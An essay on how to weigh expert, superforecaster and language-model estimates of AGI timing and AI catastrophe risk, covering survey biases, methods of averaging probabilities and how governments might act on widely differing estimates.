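Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can practise forecasting it. A researcher may know better than anyone why current models lack lasting memory. But when human-level AI arrives also depends on how long investors keep paying, whether power stations and chip factories can keep up, and what other gaps appear once memory is solved. Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of AI or superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

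Nuclear war may be the closest comparison for catastrophe. In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put the chance at 11% over the next 25 years, and the other participants put it at 18%. No one used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues worked out that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out in those 25 years, because they had rated the danger lower.

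The same applies to AI. Every year without a catastrophe will slightly improve the record of people who gave it a low probability, whether or not they understand the danger. Data on present harm doesn't solve this problem. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from current AI.

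A practitioner's estimate of the probability of catastrophe deserves little more weight than that of anyone else who has studied the question carefully. Practitioners' claims about technical questions, such as whether a monitor can detect an agent that hides what it is doing, still matter a lot.

### Which way do the biases push?

Published figures can also misrepresent what practitioners think, or be wrong in ways that practitioners share.

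| Source of bias | Effect on forecast dates | Effect on risk estimates | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-response | Slightly too late, from known differences | Slightly too low, from known differences | Reweight groups, pay some people more to answer |
| Self-selection | Too early among safety groups | Too high among safety groups, perhaps too low among other AI researchers | Recruit without naming the topic |
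| Framing effects | Either way, depending on the wording | Percentages tend to give higher answers than odds | Ask in several ways and publish every result |
| Financial interest | Probably too early from companies | Unknown | Disclose interests, compare people with and without them |
| Shared sources of opinion | Unknown | Unknown | Ask what each estimate is based on |
| Old fieldwork | Probably too late | Unknown | Ask the same people again |

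The known effects of non-response are small. In the 2023 survey of conference authors, according to AI Impacts, women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and tended to give earlier dates and higher risks. Correcting for their lower participation would make the survey's results slightly more alarming, whereas critics suspect that correcting for non-response would make them less so.

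Reweighting can't correct for people declining a survey because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harmful consequences of such research. Twelve explanations are too few to show how common that attitude is. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the results change.

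Self-selection affects ordinary AI researchers as well as safety groups. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, and so never appear in a survey of people who do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raises the possibility that career choices lower researchers' risk estimates in this way, but nobody has measured the effect.

Researchers often know which wording of a question gives the higher answer, but not which answer is closer to the truth. In 2023, the two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart. Averaging them gives a date in between, which isn't necessarily more accurate.

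Companies that need investors have an obvious reason to say that AGI is near. It is less clear whether they gain from talking about risk, which can make a product sound powerful but can also invite regulation. Safety organisations and critics have incentives too, since they need to keep donors and readers. Tetlock and colleagues tested a similar suspicion, that nuclear specialists exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons because it made their work seem important. Everyone overestimated the spread, but the specialists did so less than the others. Having something to gain from a forecast doesn't prove that someone is biased, although the nuclear specialists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

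Shared sources of opinion cause a different problem, because they make a large survey look more informative than it is. Researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and follow the same arguments online. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, and everyone is equally accurate, the average of *n* people is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

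*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent people, and adding thousands more would hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI forecasts, but even at 0.01, the researchers would be equivalent to fewer than 100 independent people.

A survey's age matters most for its forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AGI forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If conference authors have moved in the same direction since 2023, their published dates are later than the ones they would give now. Their median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three published surveys, so no similar trend suggests which way it has moved since.

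### Five estimates, three averages

Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which they calculate by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 20%, for example, becomes 0.25. They multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, which here is 0.0457, and convert the result back to a probability:

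0.0457 / (1 + 0.0457) ≈ 4.4%

Changing one person's answer shows how differently these methods behave.

| Change to the five estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

The median is a good choice when describing typical opinion or when extreme answers may be careless. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, uses medians in its combined forecast partly because outliers affect them less. But the median of these five estimates would still be 5% if the two most worried experts were certain of disaster.

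Taking the mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of the world. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also shows that the mean forecast's Brier score can't be worse than the forecasters' average score. If no catastrophe happens, the mean of 17.2% scores 0.03, while the five experts score 0.08 on average. But 17.2% could still be wrong, and one very worried expert can account for most of it.

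The geometric mean of odds suits estimates from people who have thought carefully about small probabilities. It gives the difference between 0.1% and 1% about the same weight as the difference between 5% and 35%, since both are roughly tenfold in odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this method logarithmic pooling and explains that it is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

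This method works badly for quick survey answers because a single 0% can pull the result to zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses a convention that returns 0% if anyone says 0% and nobody says 100%, and 50% if both answers appear. Answers to the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, so this convention would put the risk at 50%. Analysts can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they choose.

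The best method also depends on why people disagree. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two doctors each see a test result that raises a patient's chance of having it to 30%. If they saw the same result, the combined chance is still 30%. If they saw results from two independent tests, it is about 62%, but an ordinary average would still give 30%, because it can't exceed the highest estimate. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows more generally that averages waste information when forecasters disagree.

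Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average of people's forecasts with a more complex method that accounts for differences in what they know. The complex method did better over 5 and 10 years, but the simple average did slightly better over 25. They suggest that people's special knowledge had mostly stopped helping at 25 years, so their disagreements were largely random.

No method can remove an error that everyone shares. If all five experts gave odds ten times too high because they had read the same misleading paper, all three averages would be too high, and no one could tell that from the answers.

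#### What 241 language models said

A November 2026 study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), shows why agreement alone isn't good evidence. Kauk gave 241 language models one of the extinction questions from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers' answers to the same question.

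The 241 models' answers agree much more than people's do, but they are not independent. The models' 33 developers trained them on much of the same text, which probably included reports of the survey itself. Developers also train models in how to answer questions like this one. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Treating the answers as new evidence would therefore count some human opinions twice.

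Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More capable models may be better at assessing the danger, or they may have learned more of what people write about it. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

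### Surveys, forecasters, arguments or no numbers

Some people would defer to surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts argues that policy has to rest on guesses anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Even poor individual forecasts can be useful when combined. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that a wide spread of dates shows that many individuals are wrong, but not that the overall distribution is uninformative. In Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, the average was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. The main difficulty is that averaging helps most when errors are independent, and AI researchers' errors probably aren't.

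Others would rather trust superforecasters, who have at least shown skill at some kind of forecasting. But that skill may not extend to AGI, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes the tournament's long-range answers as more like opinion polls than predictions. Nuclear specialists' scores also show that forecasters can do well over quiet years without taking disasters seriously.

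A third approach is to judge the arguments and ignore who makes them. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this for predictions by non-experts, and suggest asking whether a prediction would seem any less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. This approach is appealing when experts disagree, because their credentials can't show which of them is right.

But a convincing argument can still be wrong, and newcomers will find it hard to tell. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens human extinction, then answered questions and objections. The audience's median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The groups were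 small, and Soares co-wrote the study reporting these results. The newcomers may have learned something true, but they had heard mainly one side's case and became more confident as well as more worried.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the numbers altogether as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that "pseudo-quantification" makes speculation look like evidence. They have a good case, because a government that restricts companies or research should be able to justify it, and nobody can show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.5%.

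However, people who refuse to give numbers still have to decide what to do, and disagreement is harder to see in words, since one person might use "unlikely" for 20% and another for 0.01%. *Value of Precision* (2017) found that forecasts in world politics became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the verbal categories recommended for intelligence analysts. People could check those forecasts against what happened, so the result may not apply to extinction. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities also let people keep track of who is usually right about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for numbers about the next few years, but a weaker reason to ask for the chance of extinction.

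A government can use different approaches for different questions. It could rely on forecasters with proven track records to predict next year's benchmark results, use surveys to see how widely researchers disagree, and examine the arguments itself when assessing the risk of catastrophe.

### Acting on estimates a hundredfold apart

Before trying to settle a large disagreement, a decision-maker should check that it is real. One expert might put the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. If the first means the risk each year and the second means the risk over a century, they agree almost exactly. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for adding up a constant yearly risk *f* over *T* years:

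1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If both mean the risk over a century, the next step is to ask which decisions depend on who is right. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a thousandth of its current level, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The measure would prevent 8,000 expected deaths if the risk is 0.1%, and 800,000 if it is 10%. A government willing to spend $5 million to prevent one expected death should pay up to $40 billion for the measure on the low estimate and up to $4 trillion on the high one. Both experts should support the measure if it costs less than $40 billion and oppose it if it costs more than $4 trillion, so they need to settle their disagreement only if the cost is between those amounts.

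This calculation still requires the decision-maker to judge which estimates are credible. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, as one sceptic in the 2023 study did, would pay only $40,000 for the same measure. The measure's assumed effect is also a guess, and a badly designed measure could increase the risk. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They note that the costs of regulation are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research that never happened or the small companies that couldn't afford to comply.

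They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as government teams that can test AI systems, better tracking of what those systems can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. Governments can prepare stricter measures in advance and reconsider them when specific events occur. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Governments would need data from AI companies to know when AI had automated that much of the research.

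They also suggest that the type of harm should determine when governments act. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so governments need to test it before release. They can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping workers, although the programmes take years to set up.

Finally, decision-makers can ask practitioners better questions. A minister who hears that the chance of disaster is 20% still doesn't know whether requiring outside tests would lower it. The minister could ask researchers how often current tests miss dangerous behaviour deliberately planted in a model, and what would make those tests more reliable. Researchers can check their answers by running the tests, which gives them feedback they don't get on their forecasts of extinction.
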